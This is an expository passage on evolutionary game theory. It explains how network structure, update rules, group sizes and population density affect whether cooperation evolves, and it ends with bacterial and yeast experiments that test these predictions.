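Cooperators can benefit even when births come before deaths, as the last two rows of the table of update rules show. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, find that they can benefit when the first step is random and payoffs decide the second. If a random individual reproduces and payoffs then decide which of its neighbours dies, the neighbours compete with each other, just as they do over a vacancy. A field biologist choosing between the rules should therefore find out whether payoffs affect the first step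 or the second. If a gap opens in a stand of plants at random and the best-supplied neighbour fills it, the death–birth rule fits. If weak plants die and seeds from any neighbour fill the gap, cooperation has no advantage on the network.

### Games in which neighbours reduce cooperation

Hauert and Doebeli (2004) gave the best-known evidence that fixed neighbours can also hurt cooperation. In their snowdrift game on a lattice, individuals copied more successful neighbours by the same linear rule as in Fontanari's model. The cooperators' share was below the well-mixed value of 1 − c/(2b − c) for most values of the clearing cost c, and cooperators could die out. In Roca and colleagues' simulations of the same game with eight neighbours, the lattice raised cooperation only when c/(2b − c) was below about 0.15, that is, when b was more than about 3.8 times c.

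In the snowdrift game, clustering works against cooperation. A cooperator's neighbourhood on a lattice has a higher proportion of cooperators than the population as a whole, and where that proportion exceeds their share in the stable mixture, cooperators become defectors.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation gives a similar result for birth–death updating and pairwise comparison. In the snowdrift game, m is positive under these rules only if R + S exceeds T, which reduces to b/c > 3/2. If b/c is smaller, there are fewer cooperators on the network than in a well-mixed population. The number of neighbours changes the size of the effect but not its direction. For death–birth updating and imitation, m is positive in every snowdrift game, so fixed neighbours always help cooperators.

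With b = 3 and c = 2.5, for which b/c is 1.2, the stable shares of cooperators are as follows.

| Neighbours (k) | Birth–death or pairwise comparison | Imitation | Death–birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 57% | 93% |
| 4 | 7% | 48% | 64% |
| 8 | 21% | 39% | 43% |
| Well-mixed | 29% | 29% | 29% |

So the same animals, playing the same game with the same three neighbours, could end up with no cooperators or almost all cooperators, depending on how they replace each other. When c is small relative to b, the replacement rules all give the same result. With b = 3 and c = 1, four neighbours are enough to raise cooperation from the well-mixed 80% to 100% under every rule.

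The two thresholds for the snowdrift game, 3/2 and about 3.8, come from different settings. Ohtsuki and Nowak assumed weak selection and a network without short loops, whereas the lattice simulations used strong selection and a grid with many triangles. Ohtsuki and Nowak claim only that the two results agree in direction.

In the stag hunt, the boundary can also move in opposite directions depending on the update rule. If a lone stag hunter gets nothing and a hare is worth three quarters of a stag, the boundary is 75% in a well-mixed population. With four neighbours, it falls to 70% under death–birth updating but rises to 100% under birth–death updating, so stag hunting never spreads under the latter. If a hare is worth half a stag, the boundary is 50% in a well-mixed population and under birth–death updating, but 30% under death–birth updating.

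### Small populations and strong selection

The rule b/c > k assumes a large network, equal degrees and weak selection. The size of the network is the easiest to correct for. Allen and Nowak prove that for death–birth updating on a finite network with equal degrees, in which every position looks the same, the threshold is

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

They credit Chen with extending it to every finite network in which all individuals have the same number of neighbours. Triangles therefore do not affect the threshold in the donation game, even though pair approximation ignores them. In a population of 100, cooperation is favoured only if b/c exceeds 4.3 with four neighbours each, 12.3 with ten and 49 with 25. With 50 or more neighbours, cooperation is never favoured, however large the benefit. In a small population, a network can therefore behave like a complete graph even when many pairs of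 individuals are not linked.

Strong selection is harder because no general formula exists, and exact results cover only a few simple shapes, such as a ring on which everyone has two neighbours. Allen and Nowak report that if fitness equals payoff, death–birth updating on a large ring favours cooperators when R(R + S) > P(P + T). In a common prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the two sides are 9 and 6, so cooperators have the advantage. Under birth–death updating, the condition is R + S > T + P, as in a large well-mixed population, and no prisoner's dilemma meets it.

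For other networks, the evidence comes from simulations. Roca and colleagues simulated 10,000 individuals under strong selection, across the whole range of two-strategy games. In one set of runs, individuals used the same rule as in Hauert and Doebeli's study. This rule gives the replicator equation when the population is well mixed, so any change in the outcome is due to the network.

Random networks in which every individual has the same number of neighbours had a weak effect on cooperation, and it disappeared as that number grew. Lattices with six or eight neighbours, on which an individual's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, had a stronger effect. They increased cooperation in the stag hunt, where a dense local group of cooperators can expand even if cooperators are too rare overall to spread in a well-mixed population. They reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game and made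 a difference in the prisoner's dilemma only in a narrow range of payoffs.

These results changed when Roca and colleagues used other update rules:

- When everyone copied the best-scoring neighbour, as in Nowak and May's model, lattices with triangles also promoted cooperation in many prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games.
- When individuals chose the best reply to their neighbours' current strategies, nearly every effect of the network vanished. The exception was the stag hunt on lattices, where the boundary shifted.
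- When individuals used the Fermi rule and selection became weaker, the effects of the network shrank and became more alike in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game.

Nowak and May found that spatial structure helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, while Hauert and Doebeli found that it hurts them in the snowdrift game. These results differed mostly because the studies used different update rules. With the same rule, the lattice affected both games similarly, helping cooperators when the temptation T was low and hurting them when T was high.

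Weak-selection formulas are therefore unreliable for strongly selected populations. For given R and P, m depends only on S − T, so the formula gives the same correction to a stag hunt and a snowdrift game with the same S − T. Under strong selection, lattice structure had opposite effects on these two games.

### When rivals and partners are different individuals

In real populations, the individuals that someone plays with need not be those whose offspring or ideas can replace its own. A tree may share nutrients with its closest neighbours while its seeds travel further. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak give each individual h partners on an interaction network and g neighbours on a replacement network. Of these, l are on both. For death–birth updating, weak selection and a large population, cooperators have the advantage if

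b/c > hg/l.

The vacancy argument explains this formula. Assortment builds up only between individuals that can replace each other, and between neighbours on the replacement network it is 1/(g − 1). An individual competing for a vacancy has l partners who are neighbours on both networks, and the dead individual is one of them with probability l/g. This leaves l(g − 1)/g others on average. Multiplying this by the assortment gives l/g, which is how many more cooperators a cooperator has among them than a defector does. The cooperator's extra benefit is therefore bl/g and its cost is hc, which gives the condition above.

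If each individual has the same four neighbours in both networks, the threshold is 4. It rises to 8 if only two neighbours are shared and to 16 if only one is. If none are shared, so that everyone plays with four fixed partners but copies four other individuals, selection never favours cooperation and the population follows the replicator equation, just as a well-mixed population does. A small number of neighbours is therefore not enough, on its own, to reject the replicator equation.

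Swapping h and g does not change the threshold. The ratio b/c must exceed 40 whether an individual plays four neighbours and can be replaced by any of 40, including those four, or plays 40 and can be replaced by only four of them. Under imitation the threshold is h(g + 2)/l, which is not symmetric in h and g.

Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak checked the formula with 15 million simulated runs for each set of parameters, at w = 0.1. The critical value of c/b was 0.018 lower than predicted in populations of 100 and 0.0035 lower in populations of 500, so the error shrinks as the population grows.

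Allen and Nowak find that birth–death updating gives cooperators no benefit even when individuals play and compete on different networks. They use this result to question the usual explanation, which is that cooperators get no benefit because individuals play and compete over the same distance. Their own explanation is that, under neutral drift, a cooperator's immediate neighbours receive more help than the cooperator does, partly because each of those neighbours always has the cooperator as a neighbour.

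### Networks of any shape

Most networks in nature have unequal degrees and links of unequal strength. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found an exact condition for all of them, for weak selection and death–birth updating with payoffs averaged over neighbours. Their method follows ancestors backwards in time. Two individuals have the same type if they descend from the same ancestor recently enough, and the time back to that ancestor equals the time until two random walks, one from each individual, meet. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for pairs one, two and three steps apart along a random walk. Cooperation can be favoured if t₃ > t₁, and the threshold is then

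b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

A cooperator competes with individuals two steps away, who pay the cost less often than it does by an amount proportional to t₂. These rivals receive help from their own neighbours, who are three steps from the cooperator, while the cooperator receives help from neighbours one step away. The cooperator receives more help than its rivals only if its neighbours are more likely to share its type than individuals three steps away, that is, if t₁ is smaller than t₃.

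The complete graph fails this test. All pairs of different individuals have the same meeting time there, and a one-step walk always ends at someone else. A three-step walk sometimes ends where it started, where the meeting time is zero, so t₃ is smaller than t₁. The formula then gives a threshold of −(N − 1), which means that selection cannot favour cooperation, though it can favour spite (reducing one's own payoff to harm others).

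Equal links are the weak point of the complete graph. Allen and colleagues consider a population in which everyone is linked to everyone, but each individual has one special partner, and the link between them has weight W while all other links have weight 1. The weights set both how often individuals play and how likely they are to replace each other. The threshold is

b/c > (W − 2 + N)²/[(W − 2)² − N],

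and cooperation is possible only if W exceeds √N + 2. For a population of 100 this gives the following thresholds.

| Weight of the special partner (W) | Share of interactions with that partner | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | never |
| 12 | 11% | never |
| 20 | 17% | 62 |
| 100 | 51% | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.2 |

All five populations are complete graphs in the sense that every pair meets, so someone who counted contacts without weighting them would classify them all as well mixed. Yet in the last one, almost any useful cooperation can spread.

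When every position in the network looks alike, Allen and Nowak weigh contacts by replacing k in the rule with an effective number of neighbours. To calculate it, they square the fraction of an individual's interactions that it has with each partner, add up the squares and divide one by the sum. An individual with ten equal partners has ten effective neighbours. If one of the ten accounts for half of all interactions and the other nine share the rest equally, the number is 3.6.

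Allen and colleagues applied the exact formula to the social networks of several animals. For Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses, networks that included every observed association were dense and behaved like well-mixed populations. Networks that gave most weight to preferred companions could promote cooperation. Whether a herd was well mixed therefore depended on what the observers counted as a link. For a given behaviour, the relevant links are those between individuals whose payoffs it affects.

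The shape of a network matters as well as its density. On a star, where one hub is linked to many leaves that have no other links, a walk of one or three steps always ends on the opposite kind of position from where it started, so t₁ = t₃ and selection never favours cooperation. If a link joins the hubs of two large stars, the threshold drops from infinity to 2.5. Allen and colleagues also calculated the thresholds of 1.3 million random networks with 100 to 150 individuals. Cooperation was possible in 71% of them, and in all of these the threshold was higher than the average number of neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues had earlier concluded from simulations of uneven networks that b/c > k holds approximately if k is the average degree, but the exact results show that networks with the same average, and even the same list of degrees, can have different thresholds.

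Cassese extends the replicator equation on graphs to networks of communities that have few links between them and differ in the number of neighbours per individual. In that model, under death–birth updating, a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) above the average degree is enough to sustain cooperation. However, the equation tracks a single share of cooperators for the whole population. If b/c is 6, and half the individuals live in communities with three neighbours each and half in communities with nine, the rule b/c > k favours cooperators in the first group and defectors in the second, but the population-wide share doesn't show this difference.

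Exact thresholds are hard to calculate when selection is strong or the population is large. In simulations with 100 individuals, the formula of Allen and colleagues remained accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, a reduction that experimenters have measured for a cooperative trait in yeast. For strong selection, no efficient method can work on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, note that exact calculations for about 1,000 individuals already exceed a laptop's memory, and that the largest in the literature covers about 5,000. A laptop can, however, simulate a lattice of 160,000 individuals.

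### Uneven networks and changing links

Researchers have disagreed about whether uneven networks help cooperation, and differences in the update rule again explain much of the disagreement. In influential simulations, Santos and colleagues found that networks with a few highly connected hubs strongly promote cooperation. They used pairwise comparison and strong selection, and individuals added up payoffs from all their neighbours. Roca and colleagues explain the effect in the snowdrift game. A hub plays more games than its neighbours, so it earns more than they do whether it cooperates or defects, and they copy it. A defecting hub's payoff then falls as its neighbours become defectors, while a cooperating hub's payoff rises as its neighbours become cooperators, so only cooperation lasts at the hubs.

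This mechanism works only if S is positive, because a cooperator then gains from each additional neighbour, even one that defects. In prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, Roca and colleagues found a smaller effect that depended heavily on the update rule. Unlike in a well-mixed population, the outcome also changes if every payoff rises by the same amount, because individuals with more links receive that amount more often.

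For death–birth updating and weak selection, the effect reverses. Allen and Nowak report an approximation in which the threshold is the average degree of a random individual's neighbours. Because hubs are neighbours of many individuals, this number exceeds the average degree, and it grows as the network becomes more uneven. On an infinite network with extreme hubs, the threshold has no upper limit, so selection never favours cooperation in the donation game. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) also finds, in simulations with two million runs per setting, that networks with more uneven degrees require a higher benefit-to-cost ratio when two players at a time play the donation game.

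How often individuals experiment also matters. In *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025), individuals sometimes adopt a strategy without copying anyone. If they rarely do this, uneven networks can favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but if they do it often, both weak and strong selection favour defection. The contrast is greatest on uneven networks. This is probably because random changes of strategy make neighbours resemble each other less, as Allen and Nowak argue for mutation in general. In their calculations for death–birth updating, the threshold rose with the mutation rate in every family of networks examined. People may experiment frequently, which would bring predictions for them closer to those of the well-mixed model.

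Unevenness in whom individuals learn from can have a different effect. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) keeps the interaction network fixed and lets the learning network change over time, so that individuals see only some of their partners' results at any moment. Every learning link is then also an interaction link, so g = l, and the rule hg/l gives a threshold of h for a large population. Thinning the learning links evenly would therefore leave the threshold unchanged. The study thinned the links of many networks to 75%, 50% and 25%, generating 1,000 versions for each, and found that uneven thinning lowers the threshold, so cooperation does better if some individuals have access to much more information than others.

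In the models that Allen and Nowak survey, letting interaction links change as well helps cooperation if cooperators can end up among themselves, and harms it if links between cooperators break or defectors can move into their clusters. The opting-out game of the previous section is an example of the first case, in a population without a fixed network.

Links that change at random, regardless of strategy, remove the benefit if they change quickly enough. Assortment of 1/(k − 1) arises because offspring or imitators stay next to those they resemble, which takes repeated replacements in the same neighbourhood. If neighbours scatter between replacements, individuals no longer play with their relatives, so the overlap l is effectively zero and the well-mixed prediction returns. Whether neighbours count as fixed therefore depends on how long a link lasts compared with how long an individual keeps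 its strategy. Colleagues who work together for years but change their habits every few weeks are fixed neighbours. Animals that join a new group several times in a lifetime may be close to well mixed, even if they have few companions at any one time.

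## Checking whether interactions happen in groups

Many animals hunt, keep watch or defend themselves in groups, and microbes often release substances that everyone nearby can use. An individual's payoff then depends on how many members of its group cooperate, rather than on what a single partner does.

The well-mixed assumption fully specifies who interacts in pairwise games, because every partner cooperates with the same probability x, but it doesn't specify group sizes in group games. Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, point out that a population can be well mixed whether every game has two players, every game has three, or there are equal numbers of two-player and three-player games. Individuals are interchangeable in all these populations, yet the same game can favour cooperators in one and defectors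 in another.

### Groups of a fixed size

The standard group game is the public goods game. G random individuals form a group, and each cooperator pays 1 into a common pool. The pool grows by a multiplication factor r, and all G members share it equally, including defectors, who pay nothing. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) gives an example in which six players receive a dollar each and the experimenter triples whatever they put in. If everyone pays, each player ends up with three dollars, but a dollar returns only 50 cents to the player who pays it.

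Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, derive the outcome for random groups. As in the donation game, cooperators and defectors gain equally from what others contribute, so those gains cancel. What remains is the return on an individual's own contribution minus its cost:

u − v = r/G − 1.

Cooperators take over if r exceeds G, and defectors take over if r is smaller. With r = 3, cooperators win in pairs, neither type has an advantage in groups of three, and defectors win in larger groups.

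Even when r exceeds G, a defector earns 1 more than any cooperator in its own group. Suppose r = 3 and half the population cooperates. In random pairs, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn nothing, and in a mixed pair the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5. Cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75, because only cooperators can be in the pairs that earn the most. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An observer who compared payoffs only within groups would wrongly conclude that defection was spreading.

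*Public goods games* (Hauert, 2005) shows that one public goods game in a group of G gives the same payoffs as G − 1 donation games, one with each other member, with a benefit of r/G and a cost of (G − r)/[G(G − 1)]. The donation game's condition on assortment therefore still applies. With r = 3, cooperators spread if assortment exceeds 0.11 in groups of four, 0.17 in groups of five and 0.26 in groups of ten. The threshold approaches 1/r, or one third, as groups grow.

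### When returns are not proportional to contributions

Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* that group interactions in general do not reduce to a sum of pairwise ones. Hauert's transformation does reproduce their example, the three-player public goods game, with pairwise interactions, but their argument holds when the benefit is not proportional to the number of cooperators.

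Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs*, study a game in which everyone in the group receives a reward if enough members cooperate, and nobody does otherwise. If a group of five needs two cooperators, cooperating changes the outcome only when exactly one of the other four cooperates. In a well-mixed population where a fraction x cooperates, this has probability 4x(1 − x)³. Cooperators do better than defectors when this probability exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the reward.

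The probability peaks at 0.42, when a quarter of the population cooperates, so cooperation cannot last if the cost is more than 42% of the reward. If the cost is 30% of the reward, cooperators die out when they start below 10% of the population, but when they start above 10%, the population settles at 45% cooperators. A two-player game in a well-mixed population can have a boundary like the one at 10% or a stable mixture, but not both.

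In groups of ten that still need two cooperators, the boundary falls from 10% to 5% and the mixture from 45% to 20%, so cooperation is easier to establish but a smaller share of the population cooperates. *Group size effects in social evolution* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2018) shows that larger groups can have these two opposite effects in many games.

### Groups of different sizes

If half of all groups have two members and half have eight, the average group has five members. But four fifths of individuals are in groups of eight, so the average individual is in a group of 6.8. Peña and Nöldeke (2015), in *Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action*, call this second average the experienced group size. It equals the mean group size plus the variance divided by the mean.

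In the public goods game, cooperators spread if r exceeds the plain mean group size, whatever the mixture of sizes. If everyone in a group contributes, the returns on their own contributions add up to r, so the average return per individual is r times the number of groups, divided by the number of individuals. In the example, one fifth of individuals get back r/2 from their own contribution and four fifths get back r/8, which averages r/5, so the threshold is 5. A researcher who asked individuals the size of their group and averaged the answers would get 6.8. For a population with equal numbers of pairs and groups of three, the threshold is 2.5.

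In other games the whole distribution matters. In the volunteer's dilemma, every member of the group receives a reward V if at least one member cooperates, and each cooperator pays a cost K, which is smaller than V. Cooperators therefore do well when they are rare. In groups of a fixed size G, the population settles at a cooperator share of

x = 1 − (K/V)^(1/(G − 1)).

The table shows the stable share for V = 2K when groups vary in size.

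| Groups | Mean group size | Mean experienced size | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups have five members | 5 | 5 | 16% |
| Half the groups have two members, half have eight | 5 | 6.8 | 12% |
| Half the individuals are in groups of two, half in groups of eight | 3.2 | 5 | 20% |

Peña and Nöldeke prove that spreading out the experienced sizes around the same mean always helps cooperators in the volunteer's dilemma and, more generally, whenever the gain from cooperating is a convex function of the number of other cooperators. Spreading out the group sizes themselves also puts the average individual in a larger group, so it lowers cooperation in the table but can raise it for other payoffs.

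### When individuals can stay out

Group sizes can also depend on what individuals do. *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) adds a third strategy, the loner, to the public goods game. Loners refuse to join and earn a small fixed payoff, which is better than being in a group of defectors but worse than being in a group of cooperators. G random individuals receive an offer to play, and those who are not loners form the group. A player who finds no partner earns the loner's payoff.

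With G = 5 and r = 3, cooperators do better than defectors whenever more than 46% of the population are loners, because many groups are then pairs. This produces a cycle in which defecting does best when most individuals cooperate, staying out does best when most defect, and cooperating does best when most stay out, because groups are then small. If the loner's payoff is 1, the replicator equation has the population circling forever around a state with 27% cooperators, 27% defectors and 46% loners.

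In that state the average participant is in a group of 3.2, which is larger than r, yet contributing does not lower a participant's average payoff. Contributors get back 1.5 times their contribution in pairs, and this gain makes up for their losses in groups of four and five. The smallest group is a pair, so a lasting cycle requires r to exceed 2. At lower values, brief bursts of cooperation interrupt long periods in which nearly everyone stays out.

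Loners keep cooperation going but do not raise the population's average payoff above their own, since every strategy earns the loner's payoff on average over a full cycle. A higher multiplication factor r lowers the share of cooperators among participants, which equals the loner's payoff divided by r − 1. With a loner's payoff of 1, the share falls from a half to a third when r rises from 3 to 4.

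The perpetual cycles depend on the replicator equation and an infinite population. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2003) reports that the cycles widen in a finite population until only one strategy is left. If individuals instead choose the best reply to the current mix of strategies, most populations spiral into the mixed state. In the 2002 study's simulations, 5,000 individuals copied anyone who was doing better, and the cycles persisted. A modeller can therefore rely more on the order in which the strategies replace each other than on the size of the swings.

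### When density sets the size of groups

In Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli's ecological version of the public goods game, empty space has the same effect as loners. Each group has eight places, and the probability that each is filled equals the population density, the fraction of space occupied. The birth rate rises with payoffs and available space, while the death rate is constant. When defectors are common, few individuals are born and the density falls. Groups then shrink until individuals gain by contributing, cooperators spread, and the density recovers.

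The payoff difference between cooperators and defectors follows the same formula as in the voluntary game, with empty space in place of loners. With r = 5, the two types earn the same when the density is 62%, whatever the death rate. But with a baseline birth rate of 1, the population settles at 28% cooperators if the death rate is 0.8 and at 54% if it is 1.2. If groups always had eight members, cooperators would die out in both cases.

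For a death rate of 0.8, defectors take over if r is below 2.5, the two types coexist if it is between 2.5 and 7.1, and cooperators take over above that. Cooperators can take over at values of r below the nominal group size of eight because some places are always empty. For a death rate of 1.2, defectors cannot survive alone, and the population almost always dies out if r is below 2.4. At higher values, it still dies out if it starts too sparse, because cooperators then find too few partners. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, found that the types can also coexist in lasting oscillations, but only in a very narrow range of r.

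*Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* (Hauert, 2006) shows that these equations reduce to the replicator equation if the population density is held constant. A modeller should therefore ask whether the population becomes sparser when defectors are common, and whether sparser populations form smaller groups. If either answer is no, the feedback is absent and a model with fixed group sizes can be enough.

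### Individuals spread at random over places

Pires and Broom wanted a standard well-mixed population to compare with structured ones in group games. In what they call a completely mixed population, N individuals move among M places. Each individual is at any given place with probability 1/M, independently of the others, and those at the same place form a group. Because both the individuals and the places are interchangeable, N and M determine the distribution of group sizes.

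The number of individuals at a place follows a binomial distribution with mean Q = N/M, which Pires and Broom call the density. An individual meets (N − 1)/M others on average, so in a large population its own group has about Q + 1 members. It is alone with probability about e^(−Q), which is 37% at Q = 1 and 5% at Q = 3.

They then ask which strategy weak selection favours when N and M are both large. Selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator takes over with probability above 1/N and a lone defector takes over with probability below 1/N.

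Their multiplayer Prisoner's Dilemma is the public goods game with a reward V and a cost K for each contribution, so V/K is the multiplication factor r. Selection favours cooperation if

V/K > Q/(1 − e^(−Q)),

and defection if V/K is smaller. The expression on the right is the average number of individuals at the places that are not empty, so the condition is again that r must exceed the mean group size. (The paper's comparison of average payoffs omits the Q in the numerator, but its payoff formulas imply it.) At Q = 3 the threshold is 3.16, whereas if everyone were always in a group of four, the same size that individuals experience on average, it would be 4. Cooperators benefit from being alone or in small groups, where contributing pays for itself. If contributors receive no share of their own contributions, as in the variant called the Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation never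 evolves in a completely mixed population.

In the volunteer's dilemma, a cooperator always earns V − K. A defector earns V unless it finds no cooperator at its place, which in a large population has probability e^(−Qx). Cooperators therefore do better when their share is below ln(V/K)/Q, and defectors do better above it. This boundary lies between 0 and 1 when

1 < V/K < e^Q.

In this range, the better strategy depends on the share of cooperators in the population, and the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture. For V = 2K and Q = 3, 23% of the population cooperates, compared with 21% in fixed groups of four. If V/K exceeds e^Q, cooperators do better whatever their share of the population, because individuals are alone often enough to need their own contribution.

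The weak-selection results are different because a newcomer has to spread from almost none of the population to all of it. Its chance of taking over depends on its average payoff advantage across that whole range, with more weight on the stages when it is rare. The table shows the resulting values of V/K.

| Density Q | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperation favoured above | Volunteer's dilemma: lone cooperator favoured above | Volunteer's dilemma: lone defector favoured below | Volunteer's dilemma: better strategy depends on make-up |
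|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.36 | 1.89 | 1 to 2.72 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 1.76 | 3.37 | 1 to 7.39 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 2.20 | 5.62 | 1 to 20.1 |

When Q = 3 and V/K is between 2.20 and 5.62, selection favours a newcomer of either type, so neither strategy is secure. At V/K = 2, selection in a finite population favours defection, although the replicator equation predicts a mixture with 23% cooperators. As density rises, the range in which neither strategy is secure widens roughly with Q², so full cooperation is rarely secure in dense populations.

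### Communities that stay apart

In Pires and Broom's model, individuals can also share a home place with Q − 1 others. In the extreme case, they hardly ever leave it, so each community plays as the same group over and over. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (Pires and Broom, 2024) derives the conditions for cooperation in this case. Individuals mostly replace those they spend time with, so a strategy takes over one community at a time.

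As in pairwise games on networks, cooperators gain most under the two update rules in which the first step is random and payoffs decide the second. Death–birth updating is one of these rules. In an isolated community of two, when one member dies, the other replaces it regardless of payoffs. Earning more than a cooperating partner therefore doesn't help a defector take over the community, while communities of cooperators still do better than communities of defectors.

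Members of an isolated community of three always play in a group of three, whereas a completely mixed population at a density of 3 has an average experienced group size of four. To allow for this difference, Pires and Broom compare these communities with a completely mixed population at Q = 2. The table gives the values of V/K above which selection favours cooperation when there are many communities.

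| Game | Completely mixed, Q = 2 | Isolated communities of three, payoffs decide second step | Isolated communities of three, four other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.31 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 3.37 (neither strategy secure from 1.76) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma | never | 2 | never |

Isolation clearly helps cooperators under the two rules in the third column. Under the other four rules, it raises the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and some of the apparent benefit of communities in other games comes from their smaller groups. In the Hawk–Dove game, the effect of isolation varies with community size, even under the two favourable rules.

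Real communities mix, so Pires and Broom also calculated what happens when individuals visit neighbouring places. They used death–birth updating, V = 2K, moderately strong selection (w = 0.4) and 12 individuals in six communities of two, arranged in a circle, a star or a complete network. Each individual is at home with probability h/(h + d), where h is a parameter called home fidelity and d is the number of adjacent places.

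More mixing generally lowered the cooperators' chance of taking over in the public goods games. In the Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma the chance fell to zero, but in the other games cooperation sometimes succeeded at every level of mixing. When h was above 1, cooperators did better on the circle and the star than on the complete network, where individuals have more places to visit and so spend less time at home. At h = 10, individuals are at home 83% of the time on the circle and 67% on the complete network. With four communities of three instead of six of two, cooperation succeeded over a narrower range of h.

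Pires and Broom conclude that the benefit of communities is robust to mixing. Their calculations support this for very small populations, a single reward-to-cost ratio and one of the two update rules that favour communities most. They do not show that it holds for the other four rules, under which even completely isolated communities brought little benefit.

Population structure can hinder cooperation in groups, as it did in Mikkelsen and Bach's threshold game. They placed 300 individuals on several types of network, with each group consisting of an individual and its neighbours. Most networks lowered the highest cost at which cooperation could persist, and the reduction was largest when links were most local. Individuals behaved as if they belonged to a much smaller well-mixed population. They adjust their probability of cooperating after comparing the average payoffs of the cooperators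 and defectors they have met. They do not replace or copy neighbours, which probably explains why cooperators do not gain from forming clusters as they can under death–birth updating.

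## Testing the predictions on microbes and people

Researchers can test some of these conditions by changing only how individuals meet, while keeping the organisms and their payoffs the same. They can shake a microbial culture or leave it still, and they can use a computer to match each human player with the same neighbours every round or with new ones. Researchers can answer different questions with the two kinds of experiment, because a bacterium inherits its strategy while a person can change strategy at any moment.

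### Still plates and shaken flasks

Biologists at Stanford and Yale tested the effect of mixing in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2002. They grew three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* together. One made a toxin, which a few of its cells released by bursting, another was sensitive to the toxin, and the third was resistant. Toxin makers killed sensitive cells. Sensitive cells outgrew resistant ones, because the mutation that gives resistance also impairs functions such as taking up nutrients. Resistant cells outgrew toxin makers, because carrying the toxin genes slowed the toxin makers' growth. Each strain beat one of the others and lost to the third, as in rock–paper–scissors.

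The bacteria grew on still plates, on mixed plates or in flasks of shaken liquid. Every 24 hours, or about ten generations, the researchers moved a sample to fresh food. For still plates, they pressed the grown plate onto velvet and then a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the pattern of patches. For mixed plates, they pressed the grown plate down several times at different angles.

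On the still plates, all three strains remained common throughout the week-long experiment, about 66 generations. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, the sensitive strain and the toxin makers fell below detectable levels, and only the resistant strain persisted. The mixed plates gave the same result as the flasks, so the two strains were lost because of the mixing, not the liquid.

In liquid, resistant cells had a measured growth rate of 1.9 doublings for every doubling of the toxin makers. Each daily transfer diluted the flask 675-fold, so a strain had to double about 9.4 times a day to keep its numbers steady. Once the sensitive cells were gone, resistant cells doubled that often while toxin makers doubled only 4.9 times, so the ratio of resistant cells to toxin makers grew about 22-fold per day.

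The researchers had predicted the outcome with a simulation on a grid of 250 by 250 sites. When cells interacted only with the eight sites around them, the strains kept displacing one another across the grid and all survived. When each cell could interact with the whole grid, as on a complete graph, toxin makers eliminated the sensitive strain and resistant cells then displaced the toxin makers. The experiment confirmed both predictions, but the researchers stopped it after a week because the sensitive strain had by then produced many resistant mutants, which the model did not include.

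### Sharing sugar in a mixed culture

Unlike in the *E. coli* experiment, a costly strategy survived mixing in a yeast experiment by Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009). Some yeast cells make an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose outside the cell into simpler sugars that any cell can absorb. The researchers mixed these cooperators with defectors that lacked the gene for the enzyme. According to *Games microbes play* (2010), Gore's summary of the work, the two strains coexisted in well-mixed culture because each did better when it was rare. The snowdrift game predicts this kind of stable mixture.

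Two measurements explain the result. A cooperator absorbs about 1% of the sugar it releases before the rest diffuses away. Growth rises much more slowly than sugar, roughly as the sugar concentration to the power 0.15. Let x be the cooperators' share of the population, and let the unit of sugar be the amount each cell gets when all cooperate. A cooperator then gets 0.01 + 0.99x and a defector gets 0.99x, so a cooperator's advantage in sugar is always 0.01.

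If growth were proportional to sugar, cooperators would take over when the cost c was below 0.01 and die out when it was above. With the measured response, the payoff difference is

u − v = (0.01 + 0.99x)^0.15 − (0.99x)^0.15 − c.

When cooperators are rare, sugar is scarce and an extra 0.01 greatly increases a cell's growth. When they are common, every cell is well fed and the same amount barely increases growth. The table gives the model's outcome for several costs, where a cost of 1 equals the growth rate of an all-cooperator culture before the cost is subtracted.

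| Cost (c) | Growth proportional to sugar | Growth as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Cooperators take over | 44% cooperators |
| 0.02 | Defectors take over | 4% cooperators |
| 0.1 | Defectors take over | 0.3% cooperators |
| 0.6 | Defectors take over | Defectors take over |

Cooperators and defectors coexist whenever the cost of cooperating is between 0.0015 and 0.5. Assortment is zero across this range, and the replicator equation applies as usual. A modeller who correctly assumed a well-mixed population but used the donation game's payoffs would wrongly predict that cooperators disappear, because those payoffs give a cooperator no share of its own help and make benefits add up linearly.

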